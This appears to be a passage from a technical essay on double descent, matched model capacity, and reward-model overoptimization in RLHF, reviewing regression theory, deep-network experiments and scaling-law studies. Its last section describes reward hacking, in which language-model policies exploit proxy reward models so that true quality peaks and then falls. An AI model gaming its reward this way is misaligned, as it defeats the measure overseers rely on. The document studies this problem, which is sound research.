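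This agrees with what Sohl-Dickstein's three curves suggest about noise, but the peak is much narrower than the few orders of magnitude in his rule of thumb. In this model, the multiplier is above 1 only from 5 to 20 parameters, and it falls to 0.1 by 110. So a large error far outside that range would need another explanation, at least with features of this kind.

### What the largest model recovers to

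The other part of the formula, S × (1 − n/p), is often called the bias. It is the signal the model misses because ten data points can reveal at most ten directions. The minimum-norm rule misses a sixth of the signal in the features it uses when there are twelve parameters, and 99.9% when there are 10,000.

The table gives the total error for two cases with ten data points. In both, the total signal is 1 and the noise variance is 0.04. In the first case, 10,000 equally weak features share the signal, and the model uses the first p of them. In the second, only the first four features carry any signal. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.04 in either case, which is the baseline for no optimization.

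| Parameters | Noise multiplier | Error, signal spread over 10,000 features | Error, signal in the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.87 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 8 | 9.35 | 0.36 |
| 9 to 11 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 12 | 10 | 11.43 | 0.61 |
| 14 | 3.3 | 4.50 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 1.15 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

When the signal is spread out, the error rises to the peak and then falls, as the matched-capacity explanation predicts, but it falls only to about the error of always predicting zero. The largest model is the best in the column, with an error of 1.039 against 1.040 for the zero prediction. Although its training error is zero, it has learned practically nothing that helps it predict new data.

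In the other column, the largest model is much worse than the smallest. The error falls after the peak, reaches 0.46 with fourteen parameters, and then rises again as useless features account for more of the fit to the ten data points. Someone who tested only 4, 10 and 14 parameters would see the error recover but miss the later rise, which a test at 10,000 parameters would show.

Both patterns also occur with less extreme numbers. Belkin and colleagues plot the case of 40 data points and 100 features, with the same signal and noise. If the model adds features in random order, it does best with all 100, with a calculated error of about 0.67. But if it adds the most useful features first, and each feature's squared weight falls with the square of its rank, the best model uses 14 features and has an error of about 0.12. They call this "prescient" selection and compare it to scientific work,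 where researchers use their understanding of the subject to choose variables. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models*, a 2024 paper, reports similar results from simulations with 50 data points. It finds a second descent in every case, but the best model isn't always in that descent. The largest models do best mainly when the number of features that matter is close to or above 50.

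#### Features that suit the target

Sohl-Dickstein's 10,000-parameter curve clearly does better than predicting zero, so its features must differ importantly from Belkin and colleagues'. With 10,000 independent features, a new input has almost nothing in common with the ten training inputs. On average, only 0.1% of its squared length lies in directions they cover. In Sohl-Dickstein's example, every feature is a function of the same single number x. If the features are smooth, an input halfway between two training points has features similar to both, and the model can apply what it learned from them.

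Whether the big model works then depends on the amount of smoothness. Suppose two training points lie one unit apart, both with y = 1, and the features are thousands of waves with random frequencies. If the frequencies have a standard deviation of 1 radian per unit, the minimum-norm model predicts about 1.1 halfway between the points, which looks reasonable. If the standard deviation is 10, it predicts about zero there. The model still has the same number of parameters and fits both points exactly, but its curve is a flat line with a narrow spike at each training point.

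A huge model can also do well without smooth curves, if every feature carries some information about the answer. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent in a linear model whose features each equal the target y plus independent noise of variance 1. If y also has variance 1, then with ten training points and 10,000 such features, the minimum-norm model's average squared error is about 0.014, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The noise averages out across the features, while the information they share adds up. The largest model in the table has the same numbers of parameters and data points, but it learned nothing. Extra capacity can remove the extreme weights in both models, but the predictions are good only if the features suit the target.

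The minimum-norm rule also depends on how the researcher scales the features, because it penalizes large weights. If she multiplies one feature by ten, the same contribution needs a weight only a tenth as large and adds a hundredth as much to the penalty, so the rule uses that feature more. Schaeffer and colleagues fit the function 2x + cos(25x) with up to 200 Legendre polynomials, a standard family of increasingly wavy curves. Their fits swing most when the number of polynomials equals the number of data points, and swing less beyond that point. If they had scaled the polynomials differently, the rule would have chosen different curves.

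### Three conditions for a peak

A small singular value does not cause a large error by itself. The error formula multiplies three quantities, so Schaeffer and colleagues argue that all three must be large in the same direction for the error to peak. The training data must vary only slightly in that direction, the fit must attribute part of the training errors to it, and new inputs must vary substantially in it.

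They tested this on an artificial data set and three real ones, about life expectancy, Californian housing and diabetes. All four showed a sharp spike in error on new data at the interpolation threshold. They then removed one condition at a time. In the first test, they deleted the training data's small singular values. In the second, they removed any variation in the weakest directions from the new inputs. In the third, they replaced the real outputs with the predictions of the best linear model, so that a linear model could capture the relationship perfectly. Each change eliminated the spike in all four data sets.

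These tests changed the number of data points and kept the number of parameters fixed. They reach the same threshold, but this isn't quite the test that matched capacity calls for, because the proxy task itself changes. More training data normally make the training error a better stand-in for the error on new data. But with ten parameters and the signal in the first four, the Gaussian formula gives an average error of 0.56 with eight data points, an infinite one with nine to eleven, and 0.44 with twelve. This is odd if a poor proxy causes the damage, because adding data to the first eight points makes the error much worse before it improves.

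Removing the training errors has an even stronger effect, as the table's last column shows. With zero noise variance, every model with four to ten parameters recovers the true weights exactly and has no error on new data. Adding more parameters raises that error to 0.17 with twelve, 0.5 with twenty, and 0.999 with 10,000. The matched model has ten parameters, just enough to fit its training data perfectly. This is the risky case under the matched-capacity explanation, but the model does as well as any other here because the training data contain no errors for it to magnify.

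Perfect measurements don't guarantee this, because a model's errors can also come from patterns that its features can't express. In a second model, Belkin and colleagues study functions on a circle without any noise, using a random selection from 1,024 waves to fit about 256 observed points. The error grows without bound as the number of selected waves approaches 256. According to their formula, it is 1.44 with 320 waves, 0.88 with 512 and 0.75 with all 1,024, compared with 1 for predicting zero. The omitted waves act as noise, and the final 0.75 corresponds to the unobserved three quarters of the circle.

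### A penalty on large weights

Ridge regression removes the peak without changing the data or the number of parameters. It minimizes the training error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights. In the error formula, the penalty changes the factor 1/σ to σ/(σ² + λ), which never exceeds 1/(2√λ), however small the singular value σ is. With λ = 0.01, no direction can magnify an error more than fivefold. The single data point at x = 0.01, which gave a weight of 11 without the penalty, now gives 0.11.

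That is still far from the correct weight of 1, but a single observation at x = 0.01 with a typical error of 0.1 gives very little information about the weight. If the true weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, the best penalty is the noise variance divided by the variance of the weights. Ridge regression then gives the average of the weights that remain plausible given the data. Smith and Winkler recommend the same adjustment against the optimizer's curse, but apply it to the values of options instead of the weights of a model.

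Stopping training early works much like the penalty. The one-parameter model trained step by step has a weight of 0.11 after 100 steps, almost the same as with the penalty. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that researchers no longer expect double descent once they use early stopping and stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on small random batches of data.

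A well-chosen penalty can remove the peak in the error curve. A large enough penalty pushes all weights to zero, so the best penalty never does worse on average than predicting zero. With the best penalty, every entry in the table would be at most 1.04, including those that are now infinite. Belkin and colleagues cite a proof by Hastie and colleagues that the double-descent shape disappears when the penalty is optimal. For certain linear models with isotropic data (inputs that vary equally in all directions), the error with the best penalty never increases as the number of data points or parameters grows.

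Extra features can still increase the error in some cases. In the table's last column, the best penalty would remove the peak, but the error would still rise steadily from four parameters to 10,000, because each useless feature makes the four useful ones harder to find. A researcher who had a good penalty and knew which features mattered would have no reason to use the larger models.

A ten-parameter model with ten data points and a suitable penalty has matched capacity but no peak, so matched capacity isn't enough to cause the damage. The penalty works by giving up some of the proxy score, so the model no longer fits the ten points exactly. A defender of Sohl-Dickstein's explanation could therefore fairly reply that his claim concerns systems that do well on the proxy. But that reply doesn't apply to the noise-free case, in which the matched model fits the proxy perfectly and also reaches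 the goal.

### Whether parameters measure capacity

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) argues against using the number of parameters as a measure of capacity. Below the threshold, each new parameter lets the model fit another direction of the data. Above it, the model already fits all ten points, and the minimum-norm rule uses only ten directions, however many features there are. More features change which ten it uses. The paper separates these two processes in a random-feature model from the original work on double descent. Increasing the number of directions produces the ordinary U-shaped curve, in which error falls and then rises. Adding features while the number of directions stays fixed produces a falling curve, as a model of fixed capacity gets better features. On this account, double descent appears only because researchers plot the two curves one after the other along a single axis.

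If this is right, the 10-parameter and 10,000-parameter models in Sohl-Dickstein's example have the same capacity for fitting ten points, and the larger one does better because it has better directions available. Adding parameters still removes the swings, as he observed. But "increase capacity" would then be misleading advice for anything other than a regression model, because the improvement comes from having more ways to satisfy the proxy and a rule that prefers the mild ones.

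The exact results also depend on idealized features. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) calls the Gaussian result well known, but adds that such features "often lack practical utility" in modern machine learning. *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression* (2020) points out that most of the theory covers specific linear models with little or no regularization. Neural networks learn their features during training, so none of the numbers above apply to them directly. However, *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (Singh, Lucchi and colleagues, 2022) derives a lower bound on a network's error that also becomes infinite at the interpolation threshold.

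## Neural networks just large enough to fit their training data

In the broadest set of experiments on this question, many real neural networks also did worst when they could barely fit their training data. This happened mostly when some of the training labels were wrong.

### Earlier sightings of the peak

Researchers noticed the peak decades before large networks existed. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on artificial data by minimum-norm linear regression. As they added training examples, the error on new data fell, rose and fell again. Opper and colleagues then proved that in certain settings the error falls as soon as the ratio of examples to parameters moves away from 1.

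In 2000, Duin found similar curves on real data while varying the number of features. He and Skurichina had already shown in 1998 that adding random features could improve a classifier at the peak. Random features contain no information about the answer, so the improvement must have come from the classifier's extra capacity.

Linear support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin, were an exception in the same early work. They improved steadily as features were added and showed no peak. Having as many features as examples was therefore not enough to cause a peak, and the training rule also mattered.

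The name "double descent" comes from a 2019 paper by Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal, which extended the finding to two-layer neural networks and to random forests (averages of many decision trees).

### Widening a network past the threshold

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, tested much more realistic networks. They kept the training data and the objective fixed and trained each kind of network at many widths, which is the comparison needed to study matched capacity. They trained two designs to classify images, ResNet18 (a standard 18-layer network) and a smaller convolutional network with five layers. They also trained transformers, the design behind current language models, to translate German or English sentences.

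The images were small photographs from CIFAR-10 (ten categories) or CIFAR-100 (a hundred categories). In many runs, the researchers gave between 5% and 20% of the training images a random wrong label that stayed the same throughout training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so at 15% a network can fit its training data perfectly only by memorizing about 7,500 wrong labels. They trained the networks for up to 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) and by default used no weight penalty.

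The table condenses Nakkiran and colleagues' summary of results. The last column covers error that rises and then falls while a single network trains.

| Data and network | Wrong labels | Peak as width grows | Peak during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (SGD) | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (SGD) | 10–20% | yes | yes |
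| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional (SGD) | none | yes | no |
| Translation, transformer | none | yes | no |

The peaks occurred at about the width where the training error first got close to zero. Anything that made the training data harder to fit moved the peak to wider networks, including more wrong labels, more training examples, and data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images. This movement is much better evidence that the match between network size and training data matters than a single peak would be, because a single peak could reflect some quirk of networks of that size.

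Their explanation resembles the one for linear models. A network at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit the data, and wrong labels distort that fit. A wider network has many ways, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels with little damage. They tested the networks' sensitivity to noise by training groups of five, each network with its own random wrong labels, and letting the five vote. Voting helped most near the threshold, which suggests that networks there make many errors specific to their own training labels, which the other four can outvote.

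#### Peaks without wrong labels

On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the error of the ResNets levelled off near the threshold without peaking. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a short summary of the research, describes the peak without added noise as "smaller and easy to miss". Whether a peak appears can also depend on the training algorithm. With correct labels and no augmentation, the convolutional network had a peak on CIFAR-10 when trained with Adam, a popular variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but not with ordinary SGD.

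Nakkiran and colleagues argue that wrong labels aren't fundamental to the peak. If a fixed rule scrambled the labels but was too complicated for any network of the kind being trained to learn, the labels would be perfectly predictable in principle, yet the network would have as much difficulty with them as with random ones. In their view, label noise stands in for any pattern that the network can't express, like the omitted waves in the circle model of Belkin and colleagues. The peaks on CIFAR-100 and in translation, where no labels were changed, support this view. But the argument doesn't explain why one data set produces a peak and another a plateau.

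*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) concludes that a peak in test error at the threshold is "not a universal characteristic of deep learning" and attributes the peak to the relationship between model and task. It also finds that test error consistently falls lower past the threshold than at any point before it. The linear models with only four useful features didn't recover as well.

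### Effective model complexity

A deep network's parameter count is a poor guide to how many examples it can fit, because that also depends on the data and the training. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches, on average, a training error close to zero. They usually take "close to zero" to mean at most 0.1.

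For example, if a network trained for 100 epochs can fit at most 20,000 images, its effective complexity is 20,000. Training it for 1,000 epochs might raise this to 50,000 without adding any parameters. Wrong labels would lower it because they are harder to fit than correct ones.

According to their hypothesis, if the effective complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, any change that raises it will reduce the test error. If the two are about equal, raising the complexity may reduce or increase the error.

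This definition lets us check for a match from training error alone, before looking at the goal. It also improves on Sohl-Dickstein's rule of thumb, which allows a difference of a few orders of magnitude. The standard version of the five-layer network has 1,558,026 parameters, or about 31 for each CIFAR-10 training image. The rule counts this network as matched, but with data augmentation it classifies over 90% of new images correctly.

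The hypothesis is imprecise, as Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge. They have no principled way to choose the cutoff of 0.1, and they don't specify what counts as "well below" or "well above". The width of the critical interval depends on the data and the training in ways they don't fully understand. Inside that interval, the hypothesis allows a peak, a plateau or even a steady improvement. It predicts only that the error won't rise outside the interval, and that a peak will move whenever the threshold does.

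### Longer training and more data

Longer training raises the effective complexity, so under the hypothesis, test error could also peak during training. Nakkiran and colleagues found such a peak when they trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. In wide networks, the test error fell, rose as the training error approached zero, and then fell again. Networks of medium width barely reached zero training error by the end, so their test error fell and rose, but training ended before it could fall again. Narrow networks never came close to fitting the wrong labels, and their test error fell throughout.

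In some runs with 10% wrong labels, the test error rose partway through training but ended lower than its minimum before the rise, so stopping when it first went up would have produced a worse network.

This is the clearest evidence so far for matched capacity over the view that harm just grows with optimization. The network, data and objective stay the same, and the researchers only optimize the proxy for longer, yet the goal recovers. It did not recover this way in the selection models with proven harm or in the one-parameter regression. However, the evidence is limited because all the peaks over time in the summary come from runs with wrong labels.

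More data can also make a model worse near the threshold. Extra examples generally lower the test error, but they also take more capacity to fit, which shifts the peak toward larger models. A model with some capacity to spare on a small data set may be at the threshold on a larger one. For some sizes of transformer, raising the number of German training sentences from 4,000 to 18,000 made the predictions worse. For convolutional networks of certain widths on CIFAR-10, quadrupling the number of images brought no improvement. More data did help networks well below or well above the threshold.

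Extra data can also harm linear regression near the threshold. But Nakkiran and colleagues found no case where it harmed networks when they stopped each training run at its best point.

### Measuring a language model's capacity in bits

Effective complexity measures capacity in examples, but some examples contain much more information than others. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) instead measured capacity in bits, using models with the same design as GPT-2.

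Their method relies on the link between prediction and compression. They generated sequences of 64 tokens (a language model's basic units of text) by choosing each token at random from 2,048 equally likely options. Specifying each token takes 11 bits, because 2 to the power 11 is 2,048, so a whole sequence takes 704 bits. If a trained model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, specifying that token using the model's prediction takes only 1 bit, which saves 10. Random sequences contain no patterns to learn, so that saving must come from memorizing the sequence.

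Adding up the savings over the training set gives the number of bits memorized. In one test, a model with roughly 700,000 parameters trained on 4,096 sequences. When the sequences were 16 tokens long, they contained about 721,000 bits, and the model memorized 715,000 of them. When they were 256 tokens long, they contained 11.5 million bits, but the model memorized only 2.44 million. A model's capacity is the most bits it memorizes across data sets of all sizes.

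For models with between 80,000 and 6.9 million parameters, this averaged 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision. Doubling the precision raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the extra bits stored nothing. These figures are lower bounds, because a better training method might let the models memorize more.

#### Where the error peaks

Morris and colleagues then compared a model's capacity with the size of its training data, measuring both in bits. A model with 6.9 million parameters has a capacity of about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 of the random 64-token sequences. Ordinary text is more predictable than random tokens, so more of it fits. Morris and colleagues estimated the information content of ordinary text from how well a larger or more extensively trained reference model could compress it.

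For both random tokens and web text, the test loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts new sequences) got worse as the data set approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the data exceeded it. They report that this drop begins "exactly" at that point, which is probably too precise. The models' capacities ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter, so a threshold calculated from the average could easily be off by a fifth for an individual model. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other data sets, model designs or training methods.

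The result confirms where the peak is, but it gives less support to the other half of the matched-capacity explanation, that extra capacity helps. Each model's capacity stays fixed as the data set grows, so test loss falls again when the capacity is too small for the data. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to memorize every sequence has to store what the sequences have in common, which helps it predict new ones. The models with spare capacity had little data, and on web text their test loss had not yet begun to fall. Showing that extra capacity helps requires enlarging the model while keeping the data fixed, as Nakkiran and colleagues did with their transformers.

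### The axis objection

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Alicia Curth, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar argue that a peak can come from plotting two kinds of growth on one axis, and that this isn't limited to regression. Their simplest example is the decision-tree experiment in the 2019 paper that named double descent. A decision tree sorts examples into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average within each. The original experiment added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then added more trees and averaged their predictions. The parameter count rose throughout, but the second descent began when the experiment switched from growing one tree to adding more.

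When Curth and her co-authors made the switch earlier, the peak moved or disappeared. With a fixed number of trees, adding leaves gave a curve with at most one minimum. With trees of a fixed size, adding trees only helped. In regression with random features, switching several times between the two kinds of growth produced several peaks. A second descent could occur in models that never fit their training data exactly, so the interpolation threshold can't cause it in those cases.

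"A U-turn on Double Descent" proposes replacing the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. All the methods it studies predict with a weighted sum of the training labels. The effective number is the number of training examples times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs. If a method averages the labels of the k nearest of n examples, each weight is 1/k, and the effective number is n/k. With 10,000 examples, it is 10,000 for one neighbour and 1,000 for ten. As models grow beyond the size needed to fit their training data, the effective number falls because predictions draw more evenly on many training examples. The error on new inputs forms a single U when plotted against the effective number.

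This objection is convincing for trees, where the experimenters changed what they were adding. It is less clearly right for deep networks. Nakkiran and colleagues varied only the width, and their peaks over training time occurred with the number of parameters fixed. However, random-feature regression also appears to have only one quantity to vary, yet increasing it switches from one kind of growth to the other at the threshold. *A U-turn on Double Descent* explicitly leaves open whether something similar happens in neural networks. One hint that it does is that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible than smaller ones that fit the training data about equally well, as *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* notes.

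Even if the objection applies to deep networks, widening a network past the threshold will still reduce the error, but the explanation changes. The wide network would do better because it smooths its predictions more, and it would have greater capacity only as measured by its parameter count. To apply the idea to anything other than a statistical model, one would then have to identify what plays the part of smoothing, since a greater ability to score well on the proxy would not be enough.

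### Whether ordinary training avoids the peak

Jeffares and van der Schaar raise a more practical objection in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. They call double descent an edge case, a surprising result that rarely matters in real applications. Developers normally use regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, or stop training early, and either can remove the peak. They point out that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and image transformers improve with size.

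Nakkiran and colleagues agree that many of their peaks disappear with optimal early stopping. This fits their hypothesis, because a network whose training stops early never reaches zero training error, so its effective complexity stays below the number of examples. Like the ridge penalty, early stopping avoids the harm by accepting a somewhat worse proxy score.

But ordinary methods don't always remove the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues report one in a convolutional network trained on some wrong labels, despite weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, the peak persisted even when they chose the best stopping point for each width in hindsight. Regularization can also cause a peak. When they varied the strength of weight decay in a single ResNet18 with 20% wrong labels, test error peaked at intermediate strengths, so a poor choice of penalty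 could put a network at the threshold.

The size of the training data may explain the missing peak in large language models more simply than good training methods do. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is about 29 billion bits. Even if each token contained only one bit of information that the model couldn't infer from general patterns, the data would be about 500 times its capacity. The hypothesis predicts no peak when data and capacity are this far from matching.

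This means their smooth improvement with size isn't evidence against matched capacity, and that matched capacity has little bearing on how such models do in their initial training. Because their data exceed their capacity, adding parameters moves them toward the match. Assuming one bit per token, an equally trained model would reach the match at roughly 4 trillion parameters.

### What theory can't yet characterize

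*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2027) reviews what mathematicians can prove about the peak. They can derive it exactly for linear regression, random-feature models and the closely related kernel methods.

A complete theory "remains elusive" for deep networks that learn their own features. In one plausible geometric picture, no setting of the weights fits the data below the threshold, a small set of them fits at the threshold, and a large connected region fits above it. But having many perfect fits doesn't guarantee that training will find a good one. Huang and Deng describe partial results on benign overfitting, in which a network fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well. In these results, whether overfitting is harmful or benign depends on the number of examples and the strength of the signal relative to the noise. So even a network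 with ample capacity may fail to recover if it has too few examples or its data are too noisy.

### How much harm the peak does

The experiments show that networks trained on noisy labels with little regularization often do worst near the threshold, and that wider networks usually do better again. In most cases this is a decline from peak performance rather than net harm, which would leave a network worse than an untrained one.

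That would be an extreme result in image classification, because training would have to push the error above that of random guessing, which is 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100. Nakkiran and colleagues plot their peak errors without listing the values, and they report no network that does worse than guessing. They claim that some networks do worse than smaller ones, or than the same network earlier in training.

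The answer could be different for test loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose a classifier with ten categories gives the correct label a probability of 99% on four fifths of new images, but only one in a million on the rest. Its error is 20%, far better than guessing, but its average loss is about 2.77, worse than the 2.30 of a classifier that considers all ten labels equally likely. Training could therefore greatly improve test error and still do net harm when the goal is measured by test loss.

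The random-token experiments do involve net harm, and we can show this without knowing how high the peak is. Random sequences contain no pattern to learn, so the best possible prediction on new ones is that all 2,048 tokens are equally likely. This gives a loss of 11 bits per token and is roughly what an untrained network predicts. A model that has memorized its training set can only match this loss or do worse. When its loss on new sequences falls again after the peak, it at best returns to about where it started.

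## Language models trained against a learned reward model

Training error cannot go below zero, so a large enough network can get a perfect score on that proxy. Developers who turn a language model into an assistant often use a proxy with no such limit. They collect people's choices between pairs of responses, train a reward model to predict those choices, and train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and they call the language model the policy.

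Both the policy and the reward model have a capacity here. The matched-capacity explanation is about increasing the policy's capacity, which may let it optimize the same proxy more effectively. A larger reward model changes the proxy itself, so any improvement on the goal may simply come from giving the policy a better measure to optimize.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the goal changes as a policy optimizes a reward model harder. Having people judge every response would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters judged the responses instead. The researchers generated 100,000 pairs of responses, labeled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of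 these labels.

The goal can be measured exactly at every stage only because it is defined as the gold model's score. That score doesn't perfectly match what people want, and the experiment can't detect a policy that exploits the gold model's errors.

Gao and colleagues optimized each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

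One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of ten responses, the one that scored highest on a small proxy with 12 million parameters was "A sponge", with 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Of 100 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was about a tornado, and it scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. Of 30,000, it was about a pothole and scored well on both. Results for single prompts are erratic, and a clear pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

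### Measuring optimization by KL divergence

To compare light and heavy optimization, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the initial one. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the initial policy writes response y, and π(y) the probability that the optimized policy does. Then

KL = sum over y of π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

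The KL divergence is the average, over the optimized policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If optimization removes half of the policy's responses, measured by probability, and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. Let u be the share of the initial policy's responses that score lower than a given response. Under the initial policy, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and under best-of-n its density is n × u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n × u^(n−1)) for the winning response. The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, so

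KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is about 1.4 nats for the best of ten, 5.9 for the best of a thousand and 10 for the best of 60,000.

### Where the gold score peaks

As optimization increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two simple formulas. They write d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the initial policy's average gold score to zero. The gold score is then

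- d × (α − βd) for best-of-n,
- d × (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. Roughly, α is the benefit of optimizing and β is how quickly that benefit runs out. The researchers chose the first formula using results up to n = 1,000 and used it to predict results up to n = 60,000, which is a stricter test than fitting a curve afterwards. The second formula probably fails for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

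For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β). Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold score then peaks at 1 when d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147. The best of ten responses would get a gold score of 0.83, and the best of 60,000 would get 0.66.

By the same formula, the gold score falls after its peak but stays above zero, its starting value, until d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its divergence. In the example, that divergence is 16 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 24 million responses. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gold score returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Optimization does net harm only beyond these points. Both formulas also predict that the gold score eventually falls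 without limit, which should not be taken literally for a model that scores texts of limited length.

Under best-of-n, errors that are independent of the goal can't produce net harm, even if they are heavy-tailed, so a gold score below zero would mean that the proxy's errors are linked to the goal. Gao and colleagues suspect such a link and attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

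KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it to produce the same improvement or the same damage. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues tested policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold score. A second comparison, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, gave similar results.

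The researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. Their result doesn't support that expectation, but it doesn't show a recovery at high capacity either. They acknowledge that two policy sizes may be too few to reveal a trend. With only two sizes, they also couldn't have detected a worst point in between.

Other experiments had different results. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, by Canale (2026), cites work in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one. Those models learned by direct alignment, which trains the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. The policy then acts as its own reward model, so enlarging it also changes the proxy, and we can't attribute the result to policy capacity alone.

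*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) separated the two capacities and used more sizes. The policies had 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, the policy wrote two short stories, a language-model judge chose one, and training made the chosen story more likely. "Thinking" judges reasoned in writing before choosing, while "Answer-Only" judges just gave a verdict. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on stories ranked by Reddit votes, rated the results.

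With a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, the gold ratings of larger policies started to decline earlier. The two smallest policies reached their best gold rating near the end of the roughly 460 training steps, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the 8-billion one around step 130. The largest policy also had the highest peak. With an Answer-Only judge of the same size, larger policies got higher gold ratings without the early decline, and the 8-billion one peaked at step 450.

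The most capable policy was the first to get worse, as Yudkowsky's account predicts. If spare capacity protected the goal, the 8-billion-parameter policy should have been the safest of the four. But the policies were compared by number of training steps, and a larger policy may move further from its starting point in each step. Raychev and colleagues say their results don't identify the mechanism or prove that extra policy capacity is harmful in itself.

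Their gold model may also have missed some damage, such as repetitive openings. When a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained against an Answer-Only judge of the same size, 94% of its stories at the peak gold rating began with the same line. A different large model compared the best stories from the two kinds of judge and chose the Answer-Only ones in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to even to confirm the gold model's preference.

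*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), predicts that greater policy capacity will make reward hacking worse. Its "Proxy Compression Hypothesis" is that a reward model compresses many human values into one score, so good and bad responses can receive the same score. Stronger policies are then better at finding the bad ones, especially where these are easier to produce. This mechanism is plausible, but the experiments on policy size support it only partly. The harm was about equal across policy sizes in one comparison and depended on the judge in another.

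### Larger reward models and more comparisons

The evidence on reward-model size is more consistent. Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and varied only the reward model's size. Larger reward models gave higher gold scores, and β fell smoothly as they grew. For reinforcement learning, α barely changed, so β alone can describe the improvement. If α is 1, for instance, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the peak gold score from about 1.36 to 1.79.

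In the story-writing experiments, larger judges continued to help even when they were larger than the policy. A policy with 4 billion parameters did best with the largest Answer-Only judge, which had 14 billion. Among Thinking judges, the 8-billion model did slightly better than the 14-billion one. Equal size was not a danger point. With Answer-Only judges, two 4-billion models did worse together than pairings in which either the judge or the policy was larger.

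A reward model can also become a worse target as it becomes more accurate. Raychev and colleagues trained policies against judges saved at different stages of training. A judge that agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of human-written pairs produced a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3%. Thinking judges were more accurate than Answer-Only judges at every size, but policies trained against them had lower peak ratings in seven of eight comparisons. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories is a poor guide to how it will rate the stories a policy learns to write for it.

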